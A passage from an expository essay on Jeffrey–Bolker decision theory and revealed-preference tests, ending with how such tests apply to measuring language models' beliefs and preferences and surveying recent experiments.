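Two of Bolker's axioms are new. The averaging axiom applies to any two propositions *A* and *B* that cannot both be true. If the agent prefers *A* to *B*, it ranks "*A* or *B*" strictly between them, and if it is indifferent between *A* and *B*, it is indifferent among all three. For example, "I use the bowl or the saucer" has a desirability of about 0.923, between 0.90 for the bowl and 0.93 for the saucer. This axiom is weaker than the sure-thing principle, because the agent combines *A* and *B* only with the probabilities they already have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the common choices in Allais's problem do not directly conflict with it.

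The impartiality axiom serves the same purpose as Savage's P4. Suppose a neighbour will bring the cook an apple pie, a plum pie, a cake or nothing. The cook likes the two pies equally, and each has a desirability of 0.8. Cake has a desirability of 1 and no gift has a desirability of 0. The probability of cake is 0.2, as is the probability of no gift. The invented figures below show how the cook would rank pieces of partial news about the gift.

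| News | Pies equally likely (0.3 each) | Apple likelier (0.5 against 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple pie or nothing | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Plum pie or nothing | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Apple pie or cake | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Plum pie or cake | 0.88 | 0.93 |

If the cook is indifferent between "apple pie or nothing" and "plum pie or nothing", the pies must be equally likely, since the likelier pie would do more to improve the news. Cake gives the same verdict. The axiom requires this agreement in general. If two equally good propositions stay equally good when each is joined by "or" to some better or worse proposition, they stay so when joined to any other. (All the propositions involved must be incompatible with one another, apart from the ones added in separate tests.)

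Broome points out that this explanation relies on the formula that the axiom is supposed to help derive, though he thinks P4 has the same fault. Jeffrey admitted this, writing that "the axiom is there because we need it". The encyclopedia defends the axiom by arguing that an agent who is indifferent in one such test must consider the two propositions equally probable. This defence is good for someone who already accepts comparative beliefs as a separate part of the agent's mind, but it would be circular in a theory that defines those beliefs by preferences.

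Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* explains what goes wrong without impartiality. Let *P*(*A*) be the probability of *A*, and let *M*(*A*) be that probability times the desirability of *A*. For any *x*, the quantity *xP*(*A*) − *M*(*A*) is zero exactly when *x* is the desirability of *A*. Averaging and some continuity conditions guarantee a quantity that behaves like this one, but it may weight the possibilities differently at each value of *x*. An agent could then treat the pies as equally likely when the alternative is nothing and the plum pie as likelier when the alternative is cake. Impartiality holds exactly when a single pair, *P* and *M*, generates the quantity at every value of *x*.

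### Bolker's theorem and the propositions it needs

The theorem applies to a Boolean algebra of propositions, a collection that contains "not *A*" and "*A* or *B*" whenever it contains *A* and *B*. The algebra must be atomless, meaning that the agent can divide every possible proposition into two others that are also possible. It must also be complete, meaning that any collection of its propositions, however large, has a disjunction in the algebra. Suppose the agent ranks every proposition in the algebra except the impossible one, and the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous and satisfies averaging and impartiality. (Continuity means roughly that if a sequence of propositions grows or shrinks towards *A*, their places in the ranking approach that of *A*.) Then there are a probability function and a desirability function, related by Jeffrey's formula, such that the agent weakly prefers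 *A* to *B* if and only if des(*A*) ≥ des(*B*). According to Fishburn, the probability is countably additive, which Savage's need not be.

This demands less than Savage's theory in one respect and at least as much in another. The encyclopedia justifies atomlessness in the same way as P6, by dividing each proposition according to how a coin would land. Completeness requires much more than any number of coin tosses can provide. Like Savage's infinite unions of events, it means the agent must rank at least as many propositions as there are real numbers, whereas a countable list is enough for Gaifman and Liu's agent.

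Zoltan Domotor published a finite version in 1978. Fishburn reports that it replaces Bolker's axioms with a complicated condition on long lists of propositions that has "little intuitive appeal", and that Bolker's uniqueness results no longer apply.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, keep the infinite algebra as an ideal but give their agents, which may be people, institutions or machines, only a coarse part of it. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. On reflection they notice that "divide the orange" includes giving the arborist the seeds and the baker the rind. London and Mohseni require that an act's present desirability equal the desirability the agent expects it to have after such reflection. An act worth 0.5 might split into equally likely versions worth 0.8 and 0.2.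 The average is still 0.5, but an agent that can choose the better version benefits from having reflected.

Their agents start with probabilities and desirabilities, so this doesn't show that a coarse ranking would determine those probabilities and desirabilities. For that, we need Joyce's requirement that the agent's preferences be extendible to the full algebra. Here, the extension only adds detail to the agent's picture of the world.

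### One ranking, many probabilities

Even a ranking of the full algebra usually leaves the probability open. If *P* and *M* represent the agent's preferences, so do

*P*′ = *cM* + *dP* and *M*′ = *aM* + *bP*,

for any numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* such that *ad* − *bc* is positive, *P*′ gives every possible proposition a positive probability, and the probabilities still add up to 1. The new desirability is

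des′ = (*a* des + *b*)/(*c* des + *d*).

In Savage's theory *c* is always zero, which leaves only the choice of scale and zero point. When *c* is not zero, the probability changes as well. Let *m* be the desirability of a tautology, such as "the egg is good or it isn't", which is the average over everything that might happen. Then

*P*′(*A*) = *P*(*A*) × (1 + *c*(des(*A*) − *m*)).

A negative *c* raises the probability of bad news and lowers that of good news, and the desirabilities change to compensate. For the confident cook, *m* is 0.902. Setting *c* to −5 and keeping the desirabilities of the best and worst outcomes at 1 and 0 gives the description on the right.

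| Proposition | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl, and the egg is good | 0.180 | 1 | 0.092 | 1 |
| Bowl, and the egg is rotten | 0.020 | 0 | 0.110 | 0 |
| Saucer, and the egg is good | 0.630 | 0.95 | 0.479 | 0.64 |
| Saucer, and the egg is rotten | 0.070 | 0.75 | 0.123 | 0.22 |
| Thrown away, and the egg is good | 0.090 | 0.70 | 0.181 | 0.18 |
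| Thrown away, and the egg is rotten | 0.010 | 0.80 | 0.015 | 0.27 |

Both descriptions rank these six propositions, and any formed from them with "or", in the same order. The saucer is still best, with a new desirability of 0.55 against 0.45 for the bowl and 0.18 for throwing the egg away. But the probability that the egg is good has fallen from 0.9 to about 0.75. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two such descriptions can disagree even about which of two propositions is more probable. An egg in the bowl is nine times as likely to be good as rotten on the original description, but more likely to be rotten on the new one. If nothing in the algebra is better than the six-egg omelet or worse than no omelet, the cook's preferences fit any probability for a good egg between about 0.60 and 0.93.

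Broome reports Bolker and Jeffrey's explanation that other theories start from more preferences. Savage's agent ranks outcomes attached to arbitrary states, and these extra comparisons fix the numbers. That is true if Savage's consequences have the same value in every state. Without that assumption, his theory pins down probabilities less well than Jeffrey's, since one can choose a separate factor for each state and obtain almost any probability. In Jeffrey's theory, a single number *c* determines all the changes, and some probabilities don't change at all. For example, if the cook doesn't care how a coin lands, "heads" has desirability *m* and the same probability in every description.

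The freedom disappears if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower bound. The factor 1 + *c*(des(*A*) − *m*) must be positive for every proposition, so if des(*A*) can be any distance above or below *m*, *c* must be 0. Savage's postulates rule out such preferences, because with unbounded utilities one could construct a gamble of infinite value. Jeffrey's theory allows them because it gives no way to attach chosen probabilities to the prizes. Joyce nonetheless thinks the paradoxes of infinite gambles are a good reason not to have unbounded preferences. Such preferences are also hard to characterize. Broome notes that they cannot have a best or worst proposition, but that some bounded preferences have none either.

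### Beliefs as a separate ingredient

Joyce doesn't think non-uniqueness counts against the theory. If an agent had only the beliefs that its preferences determine, a person with moderate desires couldn't hold some opinions that someone with extreme desires could. But a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think some events are unlikely. Joyce concludes that a theory of rationality needs axioms for belief as well as preference.

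His version adds a ranking of propositions by confidence. This ranking satisfies de Finetti's axioms for comparative probability and Villegas's continuity condition, and further conditions connect it with the preferences. For example, suppose the cook likes apple pie at least as much as plum pie, and likes cake more than either, but prefers "plum pie or cake" to "apple pie or cake". The cook must then be at least as confident of apple pie as of plum pie. With these additions, exactly one probability function fits both rankings, and desirability is unique apart from its scale and zero point.

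The proof shows that only the value of *c* is missing. The confidence ranking has its own probability, and comparing it with any one description at a single proposition that isn't exactly average news gives *c*. Someone who has the right-hand description of the cook and learns that the real probability of a good egg is 0.9 can recover the left-hand description. Knowing that the cook considers the egg's condition independent of the cook's act would also be enough, because only the left-hand description makes the probability of a good egg the same for all three acts. In the right-hand description, it is 0.45 given the bowl, 0.80 given the saucer and 0.92 given the bin.

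In *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals*, Bradley (1998) gets a unique probability without a separate ranking of beliefs by having the agent also rank sentences of the form "if *A*, then *B*". Joyce objects that this requires, for any propositions *X* and *Y*, some *Z* that makes "*Y* and *Z*" exactly as good as *X*. The cook would need something to add to "no omelet" that made it exactly as good as the best possible outcome, and something to add to a six-egg omelet that made it as bad as the worst. This is less strange than a rotten egg that completes an omelet, but it is the kind of assumption that Jeffrey's theory was supposed to avoid.

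### The probability of one's own acts

In the cook's case, the theory assigns a probability of 0.2 to "I break the egg into the bowl". Isaac Levi argued that nobody can make sense of such a number while deciding what to do. According to the encyclopedia, Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz reply that these probabilities are meaningful and that deliberation often needs them. London and Mohseni use them to represent an agent's uncertainty about which version of an act it will perform.

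The probabilities of the acts don't affect how the acts compare. The bowl has a desirability of 0.90 however likely the cook is to use it, because the formula uses only probabilities given the act. But they do affect the ranking of "the bowl or the saucer", which Fishburn finds puzzling. A cook who learns that one of these two will happen can still choose the saucer, so the news would seem to be as good as the saucer. Averaging makes sense only if the cook treats the choice as something to predict, with two chances in nine that it will be the bowl. Fishburn sees nothing wrong with this in itself, but it is an odd way to treat a decision one is about to make.

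The difficulty is worse for an agent that knows what it will do. Averaging does not allow a possible proposition to have probability zero, because joining it to *A* with "or" would give a proposition exactly as desirable as *A*. Bolker would leave such propositions out of the algebra. In 1978 Jeffrey instead gave each of them the desirability of a tautology. If a cook is certain to use the saucer, the saucer has that same desirability, so the bowl and the bin would become as good as the saucer. Neither treatment is much help to an agent that can deduce its own behaviour.

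### Evidence and causes

Jeffrey originally advised agents to choose the act with the highest desirability. This rule is called evidential decision theory, because it counts an act as better if performing it would be evidence of a good result. Broome illustrates a problem with the rule using a game between you and a twin who thinks very much as you do. You each get 5 if you both act nice and 1 if you both act nasty. If only one of you acts nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Suppose your twin does what you do with probability 0.9. Acting nice then has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and acting nasty has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. The rule therefore recommends acting nice, even though your choice has no influence on your twin's and you do better by acting nasty whatever your twin does.

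Broome thinks the objection applies to the theory as a guide to choice but not as a theory of value. You would be right to be pleased to learn that you were going to act nice, and "desirability" measures how pleased you should be. Savage's theory cannot express this.

Joyce keeps Jeffrey's formula but changes the probabilities in it. To evaluate an act, the agent supposes that it performs the act and calculates desirability using its probabilities under that supposition. This gives Jeffrey's rule if supposing means treating the act as evidence, and causal decision theory if it means asking what the act would cause. Under a causal supposition, the probability that your twin acts nice is the same whatever you do. If that probability is 0.5, acting nice is worth 2.5 and acting nasty is worth 4. Joyce (1999) argues that a single representation theorem can underlie both theories. An agent can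 therefore rank propositions without committing to either answer in the gatekeeper example.

### Savage, Gaifman and Liu, and Jeffrey

The three theories differ as follows.

| Theory | What the agent must rank | What the ranking determines | How infinite the setting must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage | Every function from states to consequences, including "reversed bowl" | One probability, and utility up to scale and zero point, if consequences have the same value in every state | Infinitely divisible states, with events closed under countable unions |
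| Gaifman and Liu | Acts with finitely many consequences, including "foresight" and two constant acts | The same for every feasible consequence, if the two prizes and the other consequences keep their values | Infinitely divisible states, but a countable collection of events is enough |
| Jeffrey and Bolker | Every proposition the agent considers possible, including ones about its own acts | A family of probabilities and desirabilities that differ by *c*, unless desirability is unbounded in both directions | A complete and atomless algebra, with at least as many propositions as real numbers |

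Fishburn preferred Savage's theory to Jeffrey's in 1981, mainly because he found it difficult to separate the decisions from the rest when acts, states and consequences are all propositions. For embedded agents, treating all three as propositions is more of an advantage. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and ben_levinstein, 2025) criticizes Savage's theory for failing the requirements of richness and austerity. Jeffrey's agent can meet both if it is not certain what it will do.

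Gaifman and Liu's theory is better for deriving a probability from bets, if someone can find two suitable prizes. Jeffrey's theory needs no prizes and leaves only *c* to be settled, but most of the preferences it uses as evidence are between things the agent can't choose. For example, the cook would rather hear that the egg is good than that it is rotten, but can't choose which it is. A guest watching the cook can see a choice among three acts, but has to rely on the cook's reports for the rest of the ranking.

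## What an AI agent's actual choices can show

An overseer of the coding agent sees only a finite list of its choices, each among the options it had at the time, and never a ranking of every act or every proposition. Economists face the same limit with shoppers, and between 1938 and 1950 Paul Samuelson and Hendrik Houthakker worked out which lists of purchases are consistent with maximizing some utility function. Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, did the same for expected utility with subjective probabilities. Their test applies to a finite record of purchases, so it doesn't require the agent to have preferences about anything it could not have bought.

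### Two purchases

Suppose the agent's operator sells it two kinds of ticket before the tests run. A pass ticket pays a dollar if the patch would pass the tests, and a fail ticket pays a dollar if it would fail. The agent pays in tokens that have no other use, and it can buy fractions of a ticket. It makes two purchases at different prices, and the operator tosses a coin to decide which one to honour.

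| Purchase | Price of a pass ticket | Price of a fail ticket | Inconsistent record | Consistent record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (8 tokens) | 3 | 2 | 2 pass, 1 fail | 2 pass, 1 fail |
| Second (7 tokens) | 1 | 1 | 3 pass, 4 fail | 4 pass, 3 fail |

The numbers in the inconsistent record come from the online appendix to Echenique and Saito's *Savage in the Market* (2014). The consistent record differs only in the second purchase.

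The test assumes that utility is concave, so an extra dollar never adds more utility than the one before. In the first purchase, pass tickets cost 1.5 times as much as fail tickets, yet the agent buys more of them. It will have two dollars if the patch passes and one if it fails, so an extra dollar is worth no more to it after a pass than after a failure. It must therefore think a pass is at least 1.5 times as likely as a failure, which puts its probability of a pass at 0.6 or higher. In the second purchase of the inconsistent record, the tickets cost the same and the agent buys more fail tickets, so its probability of a pass is at most 0.5, and no probability fits both purchases. In the consistent record, the second purchase requires only that the probability of a pass be at least 0.5, which is compatible with the first purchase.

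In symbols, let *x*(*k*, *s*) be the payoff of purchase *k* in state *s*, *p*(*k*, *s*) the price of a ticket on that state, *P*(*s*) the agent's probability for it, and *u*′ the utility of an extra dollar. If a purchase is the best one available, an extra token adds the same expected utility whichever ticket the agent spends it on. So

*P*(*s*) × *u*′(*x*(*k*, *s*)) = *λ*(*k*) × *p*(*k*, *s*),

where *λ*(*k*) is the utility of an extra token in purchase *k*. The overseer knows only the payoffs and prices, but dividing the four equations by one another removes *P* and *λ*:

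[*u*′(*x*(1, pass)) / *u*′(*x*(1, fail))] × [*u*′(*x*(2, fail)) / *u*′(*x*(2, pass))] = [*p*(1, pass) / *p*(1, fail)] × [*p*(2, fail) / *p*(2, pass)].

In the inconsistent record, concavity makes both fractions on the left at most 1, but the prices on the right give 3/2 × 1 = 3/2.

### The general condition

With more states and purchases, Echenique and Saito look for every combination of payoffs in which the unknown quantities cancel. Take any list of pairs of payoffs from the record such that

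1. the left-hand payoff in each pair is larger than the right-hand one;
2. each state occurs as often on the left as on the right;
3. each purchase occurs as often on the left as on the right.

For each pair, divide the price of the left-hand ticket by the price of the right-hand one. The product of these ratios must not exceed 1:

∏ᵢ *p*(*k*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ) / *p*(*k*ᵢ′, *s*ᵢ′) ≤ 1.

Roughly, the agent must buy more tickets where they are cheaper, after allowing for its beliefs. The balancing of states resembles Scott's condition for the horse bettor. In the inconsistent record, the pairs that cause the violation are 2 and 1 from the first purchase and 4 and 3 from the second.

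They prove that a record satisfies this condition if and only if some probability, positive for every state, and some increasing concave utility function would make every purchase optimal. A computer can check the condition efficiently by linear programming, even though the lists can be of any length.

The 2014 appendix relates the condition to Savage's postulates. A record that openly conflicts with P2, P4 or P7 also fails the condition, and no record of purchases can conflict with P3 or P5. P1 plays no role because a finite record never contains a complete ranking, and P6 plays no role because the condition needs only finitely many states.

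Constant acts are harmless here. The operator can pay out dollars whether the patch passes or fails, so the agent never has to consider anything like "guaranteed pass". At equal prices, for example, 7 tokens buy 3.5 tickets of each kind, which pay 3.50 dollars in either state. Each purchase still gives information about many acts, because the agent preferred it to every other combination of tickets it could afford.

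### What passing and failing leave open

The consistent record fits every probability for a pass from 0.6 up to, but not including, 1. Here are two of the possible explanations.

| Dollars the agent already has | Utility of an extra dollar, if the probability is 0.6 | Utility of an extra dollar, if the probability is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 54 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |

An overseer who learns only that the agent passed therefore cannot tell whether it is fairly confident or almost certain about the patch, even though dollars have the same utility in both states.

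More purchases can narrow the range. Suppose the agent still buys more pass tickets when they cost 1.5 times as much as fail tickets, but buys more fail tickets when the ratio is 1.6. Its probability of a pass must then lie between 0.6 and about 0.615. The operator can vary the prices as finely as necessary, which serves the same purpose as the coin tosses in the cook's case without adding states.

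An agent that fails the condition may still have a probability. The inconsistent record could come from an agent for whom money is worth different amounts in the two states. Echenique and Saito give a weaker condition for such agents, which uses only pairs of payoffs from the same state. But choices that meet it are compatible with any probability, so they are not evidence of what the agent believes.

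An agent with a fixed probability and the same utility in every state can also fail if its utility is not concave. In an example from the appendix, the states have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and every dollar adds one unit of utility except the tenth, which adds two. At prices of 1 and 2, a payoff of 1 dollar in the first state and 2 in the second is optimal. At prices of 1.1 and 2, a payoff of 10 dollars in the first state and 1 in the second is optimal. Together these purchases violate the condition because the product of the price ratios is 1.1.

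Small records of choices also cannot distinguish some theories. With two states and two purchases, the same pairs of purchases are possible for an expected-utility maximizer and for an agent that judges each act by the least favourable of several probabilities. Echenique and Saito show that larger records can distinguish these two theories.

In *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019) gave students and a general sample of American adults 20 budgets to divide between bets. The bets depended on the future price of a simulated stock and, for the students, also on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag of unknown composition. Most people's choices fitted some utility function over the possible purchases, but the vast majority made choices that fitted no combination of a probability and a concave utility for money. They bought less of a bet when its price rose, as the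 theory predicts, but not consistently enough to fit it. Allowing a set of probabilities instead of a single one explained the choices of only one more person.

### A test for language models

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using such tests to evaluate and train language models. The developer generates problems, records the model's purchases and computes a penalty. No one has to label the right answers. For Echenique and Saito's test, the penalty is 1 − *E*. To find *E*, the developer relaxes the test by choosing a number *e*, up to 1, and counting a pair only if *e* times its larger payoff exceeds its smaller one. *E* is the largest *e* for which the condition holds. In the inconsistent record, the conflict disappears when *e* falls to 3/4, because 4 dollars and 3 dollars then no longer count as different, so *E* is 3/4 and the penalty is 0.25.

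Training on this penalty would push a model towards expected utility over purchases it can make, without the developer having to ask it about impossible acts. Andrews stresses that this is not enough for good behaviour, since a model with a perfect score could still have terrible beliefs and goals.

In August 2026, Andrews wrote that nobody appeared to have run a test of this kind on a language model. The closest precedent in Andrews's survey is a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods. GPT-3.5's average score was above 0.997 on an index that reaches 1 when some utility function fits the choices. That is a weaker requirement than the one in Echenique and Saito's test, and the people who failed their test mostly met it too.

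### Stated preferences

Most experiments on language models ask for preferences instead of observing purchases. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The experimenters put each pair in both orders and fitted a utility with random noise to the answers. If *m* is an outcome's average utility and *v* the variance of the noise, the probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

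Φ((*m*(*x*) − *m*(*y*)) / √(*v*(*x*) + *v*(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The fit improved with model size, and in the largest models fewer than one percent of sampled triples formed a cycle. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, both when the question stated the odds and when the model had to supply them. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028 was roughly the average utility of the individual candidates winning.

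That result supports Jeffrey's theory more directly than Savage's. Mazeika and colleagues describe the options as observations about the world and ask which "implied state of the world" the model prefers. This is close to asking which news it would rather receive, so averaging over the candidates is Jeffrey's formula for desirability. When the question states the odds, researchers have no belief left to infer from the model's choices.

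The format also hides missing preferences. A model with no preference must still answer "A" or "B", and one that always picks the option listed first looks indifferent once the two orders are averaged. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores from 0.957 to 1.000 on choices between portfolios. But the model Gemma 4 scored 0.000 on a check of whether it treated two identical portfolios alike, and its answers depended heavily on an option's position.

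In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether such preferences extend to new cases. They turned outcomes from the earlier list into 100 "ladders", each with seven versions ordered from least to most choiceworthy. A model compared every version with the same 30 statements, 20 times each. If the model prefers better versions, it should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one when each is compared with the same statement.

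| Model | Share of ladders in order, without reasoning | Share of ladders in order, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Each share counts a ladder once for every statement it is paired with. The average share across 16 model configurations was 59.5 percent. Letting a model write out its reasoning first usually helped, though not for GLM. The largest GPT model did worse than the middle one. When the models saw two rungs of the same ladder together, they identified the better version 97.3 percent of the time on average.

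These figures understate the models' coherence in one respect and overstate it in another. A single answer out of 20 can put a ladder out of order, so an agent with stable values and a little noise would often fail. Ajayi and colleagues call the measure deliberately unforgiving, and they find that a rung's position usually helps to predict choices outside the sample. But a model that ignores the differences between rungs passes easily, because its responses stay flat across the ladder. Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the best score in the study but also the smallest share of ladders with a reliable upward trend, 58 percent, so its score may partly reflect insensitivity to those differences.

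### Testing the axioms one by one

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. For completeness, they asked each question twice with the options reversed. For transitivity, they looked for preference cycles among three options. For continuity, they offered a choice between 20 dollars for certain and a gamble paying either 30 or 10 dollars, raised the chance of 30 in steps of five percentage points, and checked whether the model switched only once. For independence, they mixed the same third lottery into both options and checked whether the preference stayed the same. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often.

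The last two tests do not fully test the axioms they are named after. Both told the model to maximize its monetary gain, so they measure whether it can follow that instruction and do the arithmetic. An agent that violates continuity can still switch exactly once, for instance by refusing the gamble until the chance of 30 dollars is 100 percent. As with P6, a finite set of questions cannot by itself refute the axiom. The sample question for independence offers a choice between a 67 percent chance of 30 dollars and a 67 percent chance of 20 dollars, with 10 dollars otherwise under both options. Choosing correctly requires only that the model prefer more money. Allais's problem would have been a much harder test.

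Tak and colleagues also report that most of their models almost always preferred an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls to one with unknown proportions, which they call ambiguity aversion. In their sample question, however, both bets pay if a red ball is drawn. A model that gives red a probability of 0.49 in the unknown urn would also choose the known urn while maximizing expected utility. To show a violation of P2, an experiment would also have to offer the bets on black, as Ellsberg did.

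### Do stated probabilities explain choices?

A researcher can ask a language model for its probability and then check whether that number accounts for its decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* applies two conditions to medical diagnosis. The first is that once we know the model's stated probability that a patient has a disease, other details of the case should not help us predict its decision. The second is that the model should become more likely to act as that probability rises. Both conditions hold exactly when the choices could come from a somewhat noisy utility maximizer whose beliefs are the stated probabilities.

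The models often failed the first condition but frequently met the second. The strongest models' failures were small, so their stated probabilities were imperfect but useful summaries of what drove their decisions. Comparing stated probabilities with purchases can reveal mismatches that purchases alone cannot, such as a model buying tickets as if its probability were 0.6 while reporting 0.9.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) also specifies the stakes. Suppose someone tells the coding agent that a faulty release is nine times as bad as a needless delay. The agent should release the patch only if its probability that the patch will pass is above 0.9. The study estimates the thresholds models actually use and compares them with the instructed ones. Weaker models used different thresholds when the same problem was reworded. Their choices still varied systematically with something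 like a degree of belief, but the study suggests that these models may not hold it as a probability. That weakens the case for treating a number in a model's answer like the 0.9 stored in the cook's program.

### What an answer about a fictional act measures

A language model will readily compare "guaranteed pass" with releasing the patch now. Its answer is evidence of how it responds to that question, but whether it is also evidence of a preference depends on how stable the answer is and what else it predicts.

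Assigning a model a role can change its choices dramatically. When Tak and colleagues told a model to pretend to be afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. Andrews reports Wen's (2025) finding that roles such as "economist" make a model's purchases substantially less consistent with any utility function. Andrews would assign one role for each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree. Within a batch, Andrews would word the same problem in several ways and count disagreements as violations. This is a sensible way to test consistency, but the result describes the model only in that role.

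Even an ordinary choice can be fictional for an AI model. Tak and colleagues print the reasoning of Qwen-3-8B, a small model, as it chose between 20 and 30 dollars. The reasoning includes the points that the model has no preferences and cannot receive money, and it concludes that the answer should be "Indifferent". The model then chose the 30 dollars. This answer looks like a preference for more money, but most of the preceding reasoning is about what the user expects.

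An experimenter can check such answers when the acts are possible. If the coding agent says it would buy more pass tickets at a certain price, the operator can offer it tickets at that price. Mazeika and colleagues ran a similar check with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility somewhat more than 60 percent of the time. These were still only answers, but they differed in form from those used to fit the utilities.

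Nobody can offer the model "guaranteed pass" to check whether it would choose as it says. If it gives the same answer however the question is worded, it may be judging how good a passed test and a punctual release would be, and ignoring that the patch fails the tests. That answer would show something about the model's values, but it would not reveal a probability if the question had changed the model's beliefs, as the offer of "reversed bowl" changed the cook's.

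Tickets avoid the contradiction, but their payoffs still have to matter to the agent. A coding agent may have no use for dollars. Hours on a test server would be more useful to it, but, like the cook's 12 dollars, they might be worth more in one state than in the other.

### Goals instead of prices

Richens and colleagues avoid the problem of finding a suitable payoff because they give the agent its goals. Under their error bound, an error of at most 0.01 requires goals of about 4,700 steps, given the same true probability of 0.3 and failure rate of 0.1.

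Their environment with 20 situations and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, and each needs its own family of either-or goals. One goal for every possible threshold makes roughly nine million goals in total, but someone could set every one of them.

The agent must also be competent at the long goals. If it is reliable only on goals of up to 11 steps, the error bound rises to about 0.22, and the estimate of a true probability of 0.3 could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.52. The operator with the tickets used two well-chosen purchases to narrow the agent's probability to a range of less than 0.02, but had to assume that a dollar is worth the same to the agent whether or not the patch passes.
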